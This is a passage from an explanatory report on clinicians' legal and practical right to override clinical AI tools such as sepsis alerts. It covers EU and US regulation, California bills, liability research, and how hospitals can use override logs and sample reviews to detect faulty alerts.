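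Article 26 covers the hospital as the deployer, the organisation under whose authority staff use the system. The hospital must follow the supplier's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them in that role. Hospitals are most likely to neglect the authority requirement. A night nurse who has completed the training but needs a manager's permission to reject an alert lacks the necessary authority. The hospital must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

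None of this is required yet for medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment of July 2026, moved the start of the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, to 2 August 2028. The duties for uses that the Act lists by name, including triage of emergency patients, start on 2 December 2027, so an emergency department should ask its supplier which date applies to its tool.

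The amendment also adds Article 2(13), shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The article lets the Commission limit certain duties where EU product law on a list annexed to the Act gives equal or better protection. The 2024 Act put the medical device regulations on that list. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and duties this affects, and the change must not lower the overall level of protection.

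The Commission can limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act, which include Article 14 but not Article 26. A supplier might therefore have to prove under medical device law, instead of the AI Act, that clinicians can override its device. The hospital would still have to appoint competent overseers with authority, so it can safely start doing that while it waits for the Commission's decision.

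The duty on AI literacy is less settled. As adopted in 2024, Article 4 required suppliers and deployers to do what they could to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough to work with it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on governments to encourage such training. Hospitals can find the current wording in the amended Act. Which version applies makes little practical difference for staff who oversee a high-risk tool, because Article 26 requires them to be trained anyway.

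Article 14 provides the right to override only as a feature of the software. A hospital could buy a tool with a working reject button and then discipline a nurse for pressing it, and Article 14 would not help her, though national employment law might. Article 2(11) lets EU countries keep or introduce rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, and lets unions negotiate such rules in collective agreements.

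### Why US device law looks at whether a clinician can check the advice

In the United States, a clinician's ability to disagree helps to determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software at all. Congress exempted some decision support from device regulation in 2016, and the FDA explained its current reading of the exemption in guidance of January 2026. Software has to meet all four criteria:

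1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory test equipment or from devices such as heart monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's recorded diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

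A tool that reads chest X-rays fails the first test. A program that compares a prescription with recorded allergies, and shows the allergy and the guideline, can meet all four tests. The January guidance also relaxes the policy on tools that give one recommendation instead of a list of options, provided only one option is clinically appropriate.

The fourth criterion makes exemption less likely for tools used in urgent decisions. A doctor called to a possible sepsis case at 3 a.m. may see the basis for an alert but have no time to work through it, so she is likely to rely on its conclusion. A tool built for such decisions is likely to count as a device, and its developer would then have to satisfy the FDA before selling it.

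This is a sensible way to divide the work, since outside review matters most where clinicians can check least. Its weakness is that it assumes people who can review the basis for advice will do so. The AI-trained doctors in Pakistan had an average of more than 12 minutes per case and still scored much worse when the advice contained planted errors. For an exempt tool, the clinician's check may be the only one. A hospital buying such a tool should watch a few clinicians use it on a normal shift to see whether they ever open the reasons it gives.

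### California signed one bill and vetoed the other

Neither the AI Act nor the FDA's guidance protects a clinician's job. California's legislature tried to in August 2026 with AB 2575, a bill by Assemblymember Liz Ortega. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) lists the California Nurses Association and the California Labor Federation as its sponsors. The Assembly gave the bill final approval on 31 August by 51 votes to 16, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. He signed a different bill, AB 1979, which he had received at about the same time.

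The final text of AB 2575, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), is shorter than many summaries suggest. It would have barred employers from retaliating against a worker providing direct patient care "based solely on" that worker's override of, or reliance on, a clinical decision support system. Covering reliance was a good choice, because a law that protected only overrides would have left a nurse safer from retaliation when she rejected advice than when she followed it, whether or not the advice was right.

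Workers would still have had to meet the standard of care, stay within their scope of practice and follow the employer's written policies, except any that required them to accept an output or refrain from overriding it. Some policies would have been hard to classify. Under the sepsis alert's statement of use, the nurse must repeat the observations and call a doctor after every alert. She can do both without believing the alert, so she would probably still have had to follow that rule. She probably would not have had to follow a rule that required her to start fluids after every alert.

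AB 2575 would also have barred one defence for anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the system. Suppose a tool recommends a dangerous dose, a nurse gives it, and the patient sues the developer. The developer might argue that the nurse's failure to override the tool was a superseding cause, meaning a later event that breaks the legal link between its product and the harm. If that argument succeeds, the developer owes nothing. Under the bill, the developer could not have used that argument but could still have argued that others shared the fault. If a jury put the loss at $1 million and found the developer 60% at fault, the developer could have owed $600,000.

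California already bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. With the veto, developers and hospitals can still blame the clinician who failed to stop it.

Earlier versions went further. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026), as amended on 18 June, would have let staff ask for a list of every such system in use, with its intended patients, known risks and measured performance. The Senate removed those provisions in August. The final text did not require any training, so even if Newsom had signed it, a Californian nurse could have had a protected right to override a tool without having been trained to use it.

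According to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), Newsom vetoed the bill because he considered the "solely" test impractical. He also objected that the state's Labor Commissioner, who would have handled complaints, lacks the medical expertise to judge standards of care.

Both objections have some force. Employers seldom act for a single reason. If a hospital dismissed a nurse after three overrides and two late arrivals, it could say that the overrides were not the sole cause, and she would lose her protection. As for expertise, the bill let the Commissioner avoid ruling on whether the worker had met the standard of care. But when a hospital says it disciplined a doctor for poor care and the doctor says it was for an override, someone has to judge the care to know whom to believe. A panel of clinicians could advise on that, and Newsom urged the legislature to return to the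 subject. He had already vetoed at least one similar bill, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 858* (2022), on workers' rights and health technology.

AB 1979, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take reasonable steps to preserve licensed professionals' ability to use independent judgement when AI informs a patient's care, according to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026). They also may not let AI independently do work that legally requires a licence, or use it to direct unlicensed staff to do that work. World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper, gives prescribing and ordering tests as examples of such work in *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*. A Californian clinic probably could not copy the last phase of Utah's prescription pilot, in which the AI renews prescriptions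 before any doctor has looked at them.

What counts as a reasonable step is still unsettled. A hospital that punished a nurse for a sound override would have trouble arguing that it had preserved her independent judgement. But according to Holland & Knight, medical and other professional boards enforce the law by treating violations as unprofessional conduct. That falls well short of letting the nurse bring her own complaint and seek reinstatement.

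Two other new laws offer limited help. SB 503 requires developers to tell hospitals about a system's intended uses, foreseeable risks, and performance. From July 2027, SB 947 bars employers from disciplining or dismissing someone based on software output alone, and requires a person to support the decision with other evidence. If a hospital's software ranked nurses by override rate and flagged those with the highest rates for discipline, a manager would need evidence beyond the ranking to discipline them.

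### The proposed federal Right to Override Act

The federal *Right to Override Act* (2025), or S. 2997, is broader than California's bill. Senators Markey and Blumenthal introduced it on 9 October 2025, and it went to the Senate's health committee. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027, but hospitals can still use it as a detailed list of what an override policy might contain.

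| | AB 2575, final text (vetoed) | S. 2997, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| When a clinician may override | Using professional judgement within the scope of practice, and meeting the standard of care | When the clinician, acting within the scope of practice, judges it appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law |
| Retaliation | Banned if based solely on the override | Banned if the employer acts because of the override |
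| Reliance on the output | Protected equally | No separate protection |
| Training | None required | How to use the tool, when and how to override it, how developers built it, and its limits and biases |
| Staff voice | None required | A committee that meets at least quarterly, with at least as many non-managers as managers, and union members where there is a union |
| Records of individuals' overrides | Not covered | Employers may not share them, except with the patient or in legal cases |
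| Developers' defences | No superseding-cause defence | Not covered |
| Enforcement | Labor Commissioner | Health department for policies, Labor Department for retaliation, with fines of up to $76,987 per violation and ten times that for repeats |

The federal bill's broad definition of retaliation includes dismissal, a worse work schedule, a poor performance review, an unsuitable reassignment and a refusal of telework or training. A nurse is most likely to face the penalties short of dismissal, which are also the hardest to prove. The bill would also protect someone who only discussed a possible violation with a colleague.

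The limit on sharing override records would make it harder for a manager to rank nurses by how often they override the AI, but it might also stop a supervisor from learning that one doctor rejects every correct alert. The bill does let hospitals review how the AI performs. It would be more useful if it also explicitly allowed a clinical supervisor to see a colleague's record in order to help them.

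Both bills protect a clinician who departs from an "output". S. 2997 defines an override as a decision contrary to an output, and it is unclear whether that covers a nurse who treats a patient when no alert has appeared. A hospital writing its own policy should explicitly cover cases where the tool gives no alert.

### The unions' case and the hospitals' objections

In its fact sheet *A.B. 2575* (2026), the California Nurses Association asks for rules on telling staff when AI is in use, confirmation that they can override it without retaliation, and a way to hold developers and hospitals responsible for harm. National Nurses United, the association's national affiliate, adds in a press release (2026) that companies should not be able to scapegoat whoever was using the tool. The unions also have an interest in protecting jobs. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the state's labour federation, said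 in the same press release that the bill would ensure that AI tools "do not replace our jobs". That interest helps to explain why early versions of the bill covered so much more than retaliation, but it does not make the argument about retaliation wrong.

A coalition of hospitals, physicians, health plans and life science companies opposed AB 2575. Its letter of 18 August, the California Hospital Association's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026), objects that the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override without review and expose a hospital to liability for correcting a clinician's mistake through peer review or discipline. The coalition also expected the disclosure rules to create paperwork of little use, particularly for older software, and to burden the poorest clinics most.

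The Senate addressed the last two complaints by removing the disclosure duties. The first complaint deserves serious consideration, because a hospital must be able to act when a doctor repeatedly dismisses correct alerts without examining the patients.

Under AB 2575, a hospital could still have disciplined a doctor for failing to examine patients, which falls below the standard of care whatever the software indicated. The drawback was that the hospital might have had to defend the decision before the Labor Commissioner, and some managers would have let a poor performer carry on to avoid the trouble. The California Hospital Association's bill tracker entry, *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)*, describes a ban on adverse action "even when a patient is harmed" but omits the bill's exceptions.

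The letter also makes two claims that are somewhat at odds. It assures senators that health professionals already keep full oversight of care, then warns against letting them decide for themselves whether to use a system's data. Both claims can hold if oversight means the judgement of the profession as a whole, including senior colleagues who review a decision, but then the nurse at the bedside has less freedom than the first claim suggests.

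Technology companies, hospital groups and health plans opposed AB 1979, which Newsom signed. KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that they considered its definition of AI broad enough that it could cover tools already regulated and in wide use. World Journal reports that doctors' groups dropped their opposition after the bill's author narrowed the wording, and that the state's hospital and medical associations ended up neutral. Neither the author's office nor the nurses' union could name a current use of AI that the law would ban. Hospitals seem much more willing to accept a general duty to respect clinicians' judgement than a right that an individual employee can enforce against them. Union leaders noticed this difference too. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that unions won seven of the nine AI bills they had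 pushed for, and that the two they lost both concerned health workers.

### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

When a patient sues for negligence, the court usually asks whether the clinician gave the care that a reasonable clinician would have given in the same circumstances, not simply whether the AI or the clinician turned out to be right. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) works through the consequences for American doctors, which depend on whether the AI recommended standard care or something unusual. In each case below, the patient is harmed.

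| | AI recommended standard care | AI recommended unusual care |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor followed wrong advice** | Probably not liable, because other doctors would have done the same | Probably liable |
| **Doctor rejected right advice** | Probably liable | Probably not liable, because she gave standard care |

On this analysis, the safest course is always to give standard care and use the AI only to confirm it. That protects patients from strange recommendations but loses the benefit of any tool that is better than current practice. The safest course may change if most hospitals come to rely on a tool, because using it may then become part of standard care, and a doctor who ignored it would have to explain why.

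The doctor's recorded explanation would matter a great deal if the man with asthma, whose sepsis alert she rejected, did have sepsis and became gravely ill overnight. The alert would be evidence against her. Her detailed note would show how she reached her decision, though a court could still find that a reasonable doctor would have treated him. If she had written only "clinical judgement", she would have to rely on her memory of one patient, perhaps years later.

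Following a protocol is not a complete defence either. If a nurse had given the fluids to the woman on dialysis in Nevada and they had flooded her lungs, a lawyer would have asked why nobody had taken account of the catheter in plain view. The hospital would also have had to answer for a protocol with no exception for dialysis patients.

### How mock jurors judge a missed finding

Few cases about clinical AI have reached a verdict, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues gave 1,334 American adults a short account of a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. They varied the AI's role in the account but kept the radiologist's mistake the same.

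For the brain bleed, about 56% of participants acting as jurors sided with the patient when there was no AI. That rose to about 73% when the AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had overridden it. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the figure was 50%, which was not clearly lower than with no AI. The cancer case followed the same pattern. Jurors therefore held a wrong override against the radiologist, but gave little credit when the AI had made the same mistake.

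A radiologist who knows this has a reason to follow up every flag, including the false ones, because nobody sues over an unnecessary scan. In the brain-bleed case, participants were more lenient when the researchers also told them how often the AI's flags were false. A hospital should therefore record its tool's local error rates for each period. A jury should be told if 70% of sepsis alerts were false in the month a doctor rejected one.

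*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, examines how ordinary people judge doctors' treatment decisions. Participants judged a doctor less harshly for accepting the AI's advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. When the AI advised unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not offer doctors similar protection. Ordinary people apparently give AI advice more weight than the lawyers did in their table.

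In both experiments, each participant read a short summary alone. Real jurors hear experts from each side and argue with one another, and most claims settle before reaching a jury. The summaries also described a patient who had already been harmed, so participants judged the case with hindsight. The results are better evidence of whether a recorded AI finding helps or hurts a doctor's case than of how often doctors would lose.

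### The liability sink

Lawton and colleagues worry that clinicians will become a "liability sink", taking the blame for faults they did not cause. A developer chooses the training data, and a hospital buys the tool and sets the threshold. A doctor then sees the output for a few seconds and makes the final decision. Because she made it, the patient's claim is brought against her, although she had the least control over the software and the least information about it. Keeping a human in the loop then benefits the developer partly because that person can be blamed.

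One reply is that the doctor's employer usually pays. Hospitals are generally liable for their employees' negligence, and in the NHS the trust's indemnity scheme covers claims about hospital care. This weakens the argument about financial liability. But an employer's cover gives less protection to a doctor facing her professional regulator, and none to the many American doctors who work as independent contractors with their own insurance.

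Doctors have always acted on laboratory results and drug labels that they could not verify themselves, so one could also argue that AI raises no new problem. But when a laboratory mixes up two samples, most people would blame the laboratory, and a doctor who acted reasonably on the result has a good defence. With AI, the supplier can describe its product as mere advice that the doctor was free to reject.

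A harder objection is that clinicians who carry no liability might stop checking the tool's advice, and some probably would. But the evidence on automation bias suggests that liability does not make them very good at checking either, at least when the tool is usually right and the ward is busy. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may open the patient's record and still be unable to detect an error that is not visible on the screen.

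It makes more sense to divide responsibility according to who could have prevented the harm. If an AI scribe writes "50 mg" when the doctor said "15 mg", and she signs the note without reading it, much of the fault is hers. If an update halves a tool's accuracy for one group of patients and the supplier doesn't tell anyone, the doctor bears almost none of the fault. Shared-fault rules allow courts to reach both results, so AB 2575, in barring only the superseding-cause defence, was more moderate than its opponents implied.

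The EU has already enacted much of the product liability reform that Lawton and colleagues call for. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. Where technical complexity makes a defect very hard to prove, a court can presume one. The patient would not have to show that anyone was negligent, so they need not start by suing the doctor. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and older products stay under the old rules. It does not apply in Britain, so hospitals there do not benefit.

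A hospital can act on this without waiting for legislators. Before signing a contract, it should look for any clause that makes the clinician responsible for verifying every output, and ask whether staff have the time and information to do so. They may have both if a tool produces 135 alerts per 1,000 admissions. But a doctor won't verify every letter if the tool drafts 200 a day, so in that case the hospital should refuse the clause or change the workload.

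### Whether staff feel able to use the right

Most clinicians are already formally free to reject a tool's advice, but only 38% of the 202 nurses in the August 2026 survey felt safe doing so. Because the sample was small, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 31% to 45%, though even at 45%, most nurses would not have felt safe. Nurses with a grievance may also have been more likely to respond.

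Wells and Park's November 2026 report comes from an advocacy group, and is better evidence of what worries nurses than of how many hospitals have punished them for overriding AI. No one appears to have counted how often hospitals discipline staff for this. Nurses may overestimate the risk, but those who fear discipline will still follow wrong alerts.

A hospital's written policy can give nurses in California most of the protection they did not get from AB 2575. It works best if it bases judgments on the care given rather than on agreement with the machine, and if it includes examples for managers. These examples are for the sepsis alert.

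| What happened | How the hospital responds |
|---|---|
| A doctor examined the patient, recorded her reasons and rejected an alert that proved correct | No discipline. Colleagues review the case to learn from it |
| A doctor rejected a correct alert without seeing the patient | The doctor's supervisor deals with it as a failure to examine, as they would without any AI |
| A nurse followed a false alert as the procedure required | No discipline. The local lead checks the threshold |
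| A nurse thought an alert was false and did not call the doctor | The supervisor deals with the missed call, and asks whether she was too busy to make it |
| A nurse called for help when there was no alert, and the patient was well | No discipline, however often it happens, although she may want more training |

Clinicians from outside the ward should decide disputed cases, which meets the governor's objection about expertise. The policy should also forbid the lesser penalties on the federal list, such as worse shifts, and drop the "solely" test. If an override played any real part in a decision to discipline someone, the panel should ask whether the care was poor enough to justify the penalty regardless of the override.

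## Using override records to find faults and decide when to stop

A hospital that judges staff by the care they gave, rather than by how often they agreed with the software, has to find out which overrides were right. It can start with the override log. It can also use the log to detect a faulty alert or a ward with too few doctors, provided that someone reads the individual cases and doesn't just count them.

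### What the log must hold

Singh and colleagues would record seven things: the patient's condition at the time, the advice, the clinician's response, what the clinician actually did, who the clinician was, the organisation's circumstances, and the later outcome. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* (2026) adds the software version, and sensibly suggests writing down enough for someone to reconstruct the case afterwards. This is an entry for the man with asthma whose sepsis alert the doctor rejected.

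| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time, place and staff | 2.10 p.m., medical ward, ward doctor in the seventh hour of her shift |
| Tool | Version 2.3, with the threshold set at launch |
| Inputs | Pulse 118, breathing rate 24, temperature 37.1°C, white cells 15, and the time of each |
| Output | Sepsis alert, which the doctor opened at 2.30 p.m. |
| Response | Deferred until 3 p.m., then rejected |
| Action | No antibiotics, hourly observations until 7 p.m. |
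| Reason | "I have information the system lacks" (salbutamol and steroids) |
| Later result | Added after a week: no infection found |
| Reviewers' verdict | Added if they sample the case: alert false, override right |

The software can fill in most of each override record. Singh and colleagues consider even ten seconds of data entry too much where clinicians handle dozens of recommendations an hour, so the doctor should need only a click or two. They also want the log in place before the tool is used on its first patient, because adding it to a finished product is much harder.

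To find the patients the tool missed, the hospital also needs every score below the threshold and the entries staff make when they act without an alert.

### Two wards with the same override rate

Suppose two wards each admit 1,000 patients and receive the 135 sepsis alerts the hospital expected, 40 true and 95 false. Reviewers then check every case.

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts overridden | 85 | 65 |
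| True alerts overridden | 10 | 30 |
| True alerts followed | 30 | 10 |
| False alerts followed | 10 | 30 |
| **Override rate** | **70%** | **70%** |
| **Wrong overrides, as a share of true alerts** | **25%** | **75%** |
| **Wrong acceptances, as a share of false alerts** | **11%** | **32%** |

Both wards have the same override rate as staff who never make a mistake, but Ward A made the right decision on 115 alerts and Ward B on only 75. Ward B did slightly worse than chance, since staff who overrode 95 alerts at random would have rejected about 28 true alerts and 67 false ones. Whatever Ward B's staff look at before they dismiss an alert isn't helping them recognise sepsis.

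The two wards can also be used to test fixed limits. Suppose a hospital treats an override rate under 5% as a sign of over-reliance. That would be right for the sepsis alert, because staff who override at most 6 of 135 alerts must be following at least 89 false ones. But if a tool is right 98 times out of 100, staff who make no mistakes override 2% of its outputs, and the limit would wrongly class them as over-reliant. The limit would also miss over-reliance in a ward that overrides half its sepsis alerts. Such a ward rejects about 68 of the 135, so it must be following at least 27 false ones.

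A better method is to compare the number of overrides with the number of wrong outputs. If there are fewer overrides than wrong outputs, the difference is the minimum number of wrong outputs that staff accepted. If there are more, it is the minimum number of correct outputs that they overrode. A ward that overrides 90% of these alerts, or about 122, has rejected at least 27 true ones. At 70% the minimum is zero, although Ward B made 60 mistakes. An override rate far from the expected one therefore proves that staff are making mistakes, but they may also be making many when the rate is close to it.

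### Reviewing a sample

Once the tool is established, few hospitals will have time to review every case. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 coaching conversations, warns that clinicians who review cases occasionally are likely to miss important failures, while those who must review every case make mistakes through fatigue. A random sample that includes both accepted and overridden outputs avoids these problems.

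Two clinicians from outside the ward should review each case. They first decide whether the patient had sepsis when the alert went off, using everything in the record, including later tests, but as far as possible without seeing how the staff responded. They then judge whether the response was reasonable given what the staff knew at the time. The first judgment determines whether the override or acceptance counts as right or wrong, and the second matters for training and discipline.

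The hospital has to scale up each part of the sample separately. If reviewers draw 30 of Ward A's 40 followed alerts and 30 of its 95 overridden ones, they should find about 23 true alerts in the first group and 3 in the second. Adding these together would suggest that staff overrode 3 of 26 true alerts, or 12%, which is too low because the sample contains three quarters of the followed alerts but less than a third of the overridden ones. Scaling both groups up to full size, so that 3 in 30 overridden alerts becomes about 10 in 95, gives the correct figure of 25%.

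A sample is also subject to chance, so three true alerts among 30 overrides could mean anywhere from 3 to about 23 among all 95. Reviewing all 135 alerts at ten minutes each would take less than 23 hours, which may be worthwhile in the first months.

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find missed cases. Only 10 of the 865 patients without an alert have sepsis, so a sample of 100 would contain about one. Reviewers can find missed cases far more efficiently by starting with patients who were later diagnosed with sepsis, or moved unexpectedly to intensive care, and checking whether the tool had flagged them.

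### Why outcomes mislead

Having reviewers judge each alert takes longer than comparing how patients fared after staff followed or overrode it, but that comparison can mislead because the clinicians' actions affect the outcome. A patient with early sepsis who gets antibiotics at once may be well the next day, which makes a correct alert look like a false alarm. If a patient with a virus gets the same antibiotics and recovers, the false alert looks like a success.

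Clinicians also tend to follow alerts about patients who look ill. Suppose these were the deaths in Ward A.

| | Followed | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 3 of 30 died (10%) | 2 of 10 died (20%) |
| Patients without sepsis | 0 of 10 died | 1 of 85 died (1%) |
| **All alerts** | **3 of 40 died (7.5%)** | **3 of 95 died (3.2%)** |

The bottom row makes following the alert look more than twice as dangerous as overriding it, because most patients whose alerts staff followed had sepsis and most whose alerts they overrode did not. Among patients with sepsis, deaths were half as common when staff followed the alert. This comparison is not a fair test either, because the patients whose sepsis staff missed may have been less ill to begin with, or older.

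Singh and colleagues accept that outcomes alone do not show whether an override was right. They call for statistical methods that compare similar patients, but these methods can adjust only for recorded differences. They also point out that some outcomes never reach the record, for instance when a patient goes to another hospital. Deaths and hospital admissions are easier to capture than a slow decline at home. A hospital should therefore use bad outcomes to choose cases for review, and let the reviewers decide whether each override was right.

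### Which response each pattern calls for

Ward B has a problem, but the totals do not show what it is. Suppose 24 of its 30 wrong overrides happened at night, when one doctor covers four wards. A course on sepsis would change little, because nobody was free to examine the patients. If the wrong overrides were instead spread evenly over the day but came mostly from staff who joined after the launch, training would be the obvious remedy.

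| Pattern in the reviewed cases | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One ward's newer staff override true alerts at all hours | They missed the training | Retrain them with the ward's own cases |
| Wrong overrides increase at night or late in shifts | Too few people to answer | Add cover, or send alerts to someone who is free |
| Doctors who are not treating the patient dismiss nearly every alert | The alert goes to the wrong role | Narrow the list of people who receive it |
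| Nearly every alert is false in patients who have just inhaled salbutamol | The tool ignores the drug's effect on the pulse | Repair the alert, and exclude these patients until then |
| Every ward correctly rejects a very large number of alerts | The threshold is too low for these patients | Raise it, after working out how many more cases it will miss |
| Mistakes jump on every ward on the day of an update | The new version has a fault | Suspend it and return to the old version |

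Good overall figures can hide a failure in one group, as *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026) warns. The sepsis tool finds 40 of 50 patients with sepsis. If 10 of the 50 are over 85 and it finds only 4 of them, it finds 90% of the younger patients but 40% of the oldest. The right response is to stop relying on the tool for the oldest patients rather than change the threshold for everyone.

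A hospital can divide its override figures only so finely. Splitting 135 alerts by three roles, three shifts and five patient groups leaves an average of three in each combination, and some combinations will look alarming by chance. Unless patients are in danger now, the hospital should check that a pattern recurs in the next batch of cases before changing the tool. Each software version also needs its own expected override rate. At the lower threshold described earlier, 19% of alerts are right, so staff who judged every alert correctly would override 81%.

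### Finding the faulty alerts among 1,500

Large hospitals have too many alerts to review each one this closely. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, published in 2025 by a team from the Mayo Clinic, describes a way to find the worst ones first. The alerts used fixed rules, not machine learning.

The team first screened six months of records from 2023. Of 51 million alert events, about 3.7 million interrupted someone, and these came from some 1,500 different alerts. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Eight of them had fired at a steady rate, and three had become much more frequent. The team looked for any alert whose frequency had at least doubled or halved. It then sorted the alerts again by hospital, role and department, which takes longer but shows who receives them.

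To identify causes, the team showed the results to an existing panel of more than 30 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and technical staff. The most overridden alert warned that nobody had verified a patient's home medicines. Staff took no action on 99% of its 303,166 appearances, which made up 13% of all overrides. According to the panel, it fired when doctors started on the medicines list before the pharmacists had finished their part. Training in drug safety would not fix this timing problem.

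One of the three rising alerts was unfamiliar to the panel, so the team interviewed the people involved. The alert warned that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no change to its code, but Mayo had just ended its universal masking policy for COVID-19. In addition, the alert's designers had meant it for infection control staff, but it was going to bedside nurses, who did not regard the task as theirs. The team recommended sending it only to infection control staff, without interrupting them.

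This is an efficient way to decide where to look, but the team did not check patients' records to see whether the overridden alerts were right. An alert about suicidal thoughts had an override rate of 98%, and how to fix it depends on how many of those patients were in danger. The paper also reports no results from the redesigned alert. About half of the interruptions came from regulatory or compliance alerts, which a hospital may not be free to remove.

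Counting overrides cannot reveal when a tool fails to prompt clinicians. KFF Health News' *Health care AI, intended to save money* (2025) describes software at the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals that predicts which cancer patients are likely to die and prompts doctors to ask those patients what care they want. Its predictions became seven percentage points worse during the pandemic. According to the oncologist who led a study of the software, it failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation. A routine technical check uncovered the decline.

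### The hazard of training a model on overrides

A supplier may offer to retrain its software on a hospital's overrides. Ward B's log would be poor training data. Labelling every override "no sepsis" and every acceptance "sepsis" would mislabel 60 of the 135 patients, including 30 of the 40 who had sepsis. Even with Ward A's log, this method would mislabel 20 patients.

Some of these mistakes are systematic, which makes them harder to correct. Singh and colleagues use the term suppression bias for what happens when advice is right but difficult to carry out. In the earlier example, 35 of 50 clinicians reject good advice to start a heart failure medicine because they are unsure how to do it. Software that learned from the majority would drop the advice and favour referral to a specialist. The patients who lost out would be those whose clinicians most needed help.

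Their remedy is to give more weight to skilled clinicians. Each clinician has an estimated skill between 0 and 1, and their weight is a fixed amount plus an extra amount multiplied by that skill. Suppose the 35 who reject the advice have a skill of 0.2, the 15 who accept it have 0.9, and the fixed amount is 1. If we treat the method as a simple weighted vote, an extra amount of 2 gives the 35 a total of 49 and the 15 a total of 42, so the good advice is still dropped. With an extra amount of 4, the totals are 63 and 69, so the advice is kept.

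The method's result depends on how much extra weight skill gets and on the estimates of skill, so Singh and colleagues go too far in calling it "robust to suppression bias by construction". The software rates a clinician as skilled when it can predict her choices well, so it could rate a doctor who rightly rejects its bad advice as unskilled. To guard against this, Singh and colleagues would check the finished model against patients' outcomes, which are themselves hard to interpret. If the most skilled clinicians share a bad habit, the extra weight makes the software learn it faster.

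Once the software stops giving a piece of advice, override records can't show that dropping it was a mistake, because clinicians cannot accept or reject advice they never see. The override rate also falls, which looks like progress. A hospital can detect the problem by keeping a list of the recommendations the software used to make, comparing it with current guidelines after each update, and running old test cases to see which recommendations no longer appear. Training the software on the reviewers' verdicts is also much safer than training it on what staff clicked.

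### When staff know that someone is counting

Singh and colleagues also propose a dashboard that would show supervisors which clinicians have gaps in which kinds of care. Supervisors could then direct help to those who need it, but clinicians might start clicking whatever keeps them off the list, and the log would no longer be a reliable record of what they think.

A target makes this worse. Suppose managers tell both wards to cut their override rate from 70% to 50%, so each has to follow 27 more alerts. If staff choose these at random from the alerts they now reject, Ward A will treat 3 more patients with sepsis and 24 more without it. Ward B will treat about 9 more with sepsis and 18 more without it. Both wards will meet the target, but Ward B will still reject about 21 of its 40 true alerts.

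One easily checked sign of this is a drop in the override rate in the week the dashboard appears, although the tool and the patients are the same. Staff may also record acceptances without placing the matching orders, defer alerts and never return to them, or stop opening the tool. A hospital can reduce the temptation by publishing figures only for whole wards and by always reporting wrong overrides and wrong acceptances together. A supervisor who needs to help one doctor should discuss that doctor's reviewed cases with her, not her override rate.

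### Incident reports

An override log shows how often something happens, but one dangerous event can be missed among hundreds of routine entries. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, advises hospitals to define what counts as an AI-related safety event, add AI categories to their incident forms, and give frontline staff a way to flag worrying outputs. Without such a category, staff may report late antibiotics without recording that the ward was relying on an alert that did not go off.

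A correct override can also be an incident. If a nurse stops fluids that would have flooded a patient's lungs, the patient is unharmed, but the next nurse may not notice in time, so the hospital should treat the event as a near miss. It should not ask for a report on each of the 95 false sepsis alerts, since staff would soon stop reporting anything. A reasonable rule is to report an output if following it could have caused serious harm or if the tool seems to have malfunctioned.

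Other hospitals may be using the same product. The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI recommend voluntary, blinded reporting, in which a hospital sends details of a problem to an independent organisation without identifying itself or its patients. Reportable problems include unsafe recommendations, biased outputs and a marked decline in performance after an update. Blinding makes it easier for a hospital to admit a problem, but because reporting is voluntary, nobody can tell from the number of reports how common the problem is. If the tool is a regulated device, the guidance also refers hospitals to the regulator's reporting system.

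Those systems work only if clinicians know about them. Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) summarises 761 responses to a British consultation on regulating medical AI. Many clinicians did not know that the Yellow Card scheme, through which they report side effects and faulty devices, already covers devices that use AI.

### Updates that add a function

Some updates change a tool's functions as well as its performance. Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), reviewed the country's 12 most widely used AI scribes. Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026) reports that eight had functions likely to make them medical devices, and the TGA needed more information about another two. Many of these products had started out as tools for transcription and paperwork. The review covered only the market leaders among about 100 suppliers,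 so the proportion may differ for the rest.

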